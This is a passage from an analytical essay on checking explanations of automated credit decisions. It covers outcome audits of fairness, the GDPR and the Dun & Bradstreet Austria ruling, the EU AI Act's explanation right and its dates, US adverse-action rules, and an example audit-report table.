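One reply to Bordt and colleagues is to have a regulator, rather than the provider, choose the explanation method, its settings and its reference data. Each applicant would then have only one correct explanation under those rules, and a proof like the one in *ExpProof* could show that the provider computed it. This would stop the provider from cherry-picking counterfactuals, although the regulator's method wouldn't be the only reasonable one.

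Fixing the method in advance also lets a dishonest provider train a model whose explanations look innocent under that method. A regulator could reduce this risk by making the provider commit to its model first and announcing the method afterwards.

Another reply is to use explanations for recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different decision. Such advice doesn't have to give the only correct reason. If the bank says it would approve the applicant who earns $31,000 once she earns $36,500, one query can check this. A regulator could also require the bank to honour the offer for six months if her other details stay the same. But the bank would still choose among many possible offers and could avoid any that revealed the role of her sex or race, so accurate advice is no evidence that it doesn't discriminate.

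The third reply is to audit outcomes. Zhou and Joachims recommend examining the decisions and their effects rather than prioritizing the provider's account of them. With query access, an auditor can run an independent set of cases through the classifier and compare approval rates across groups. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group. In lending, equal opportunity requires people who would repay to be approved at the same rate in each group.

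Suppose a bank approves 350 of 500 applicants from one group and 250 of 500 from another. The approval rates are 70 and 50 per cent, so the bank fails demographic parity whatever reasons it gave. Now suppose 400 applicants in the first group would have repaid, and the bank approved 320 of them. In the second group, 300 would have repaid, and it approved 240. The bank approved 80 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. The auditor should decide which measure matters before seeing the results. Equal opportunity is harder to compute in practice, because nobody observes whether the people the bank turned down would have repaid.

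Outcome audits are the best of these options for detecting discrimination, because the provider can't improve the result by rewording its reasons. But they require data on group membership and don't tell an applicant why the bank turned her down.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on the meaning of this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025.

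A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company that produced the score, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. An Austrian court found this insufficient. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

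*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling, says that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

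The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, since a plausible reason that played no part in the score would not satisfy them. But the press release includes no measure or threshold for checking this. As a practical check, an expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the company disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. This would have given her a form of pooled access.

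Regulators already have stronger powers. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a supervisory authority obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its tasks, and Article 54 binds its staff to secrecy. An authority could use these powers to collect the facts, decisions and reasons needed for an audit.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article includes no method for testing whether the explanation is faithful.

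According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems in July 2026, including those that assess credit. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk and regulate them will now apply from 2 December 2027.

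Article 86 is in a different chapter. The exceptions listed in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* don't include that chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. The right to an explanation therefore appears to be in force, but the rules that determine which systems it covers are not. Until December 2027, a provider could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk for this purpose.

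**US adverse-action notices.** Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a denial or tell applicants that they can request them. Its official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary thus requires faithfulness and suggests a length limit, but lenders don't have to report how well their reasons fit their decisions overall.

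The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons, so a lender can sometimes lawfully choose which reason to put first. A lender that uses a scoring system may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for payment history (the figures are invented). People who only just passed average 25 and 22, so she is 5 points behind them on income and 7 on payment history, which makes payment history her weakest point. All applicants average 35 and 28, so she is 15 points behind that average on income and 13 on payment history, which makes income her weakest point.

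### What an audit report should state

None of these laws specifies how to report an audit of explanations. The table lists what readers need to interpret the scores or repeat the work. The example entries are for the invented bank that limited its reasons to three conditions.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Population and sample size | 1,000 applications drawn at random from all those decided in 2025, including approvals |
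| Access | pooled facts, decisions and reasons, with no queries |
| Length limit | three conditions, fixed before scoring |
| "Applies to" rule | all the conditions are true of the applicant, whatever the decision; incomes grouped in bands of $5,000 |
| Share justified | 0.88; the 120 unexplained cases stay in the comparison groups |
| Chance agreement | 0.545, with 65 per cent of applications approved |
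| Consistency | 0.91, or up to 1.00 allowing for reasons that occur only once |
| Sufficiency | 0.94, on cases the bank didn't use to find its reasons |
| Uniqueness | 0.09, counting cases whose reason no other case received |
| Rivals tried | 20 extra fields under the same length limit; the best, postcode, raised sufficiency by 0.01 on held-out cases |
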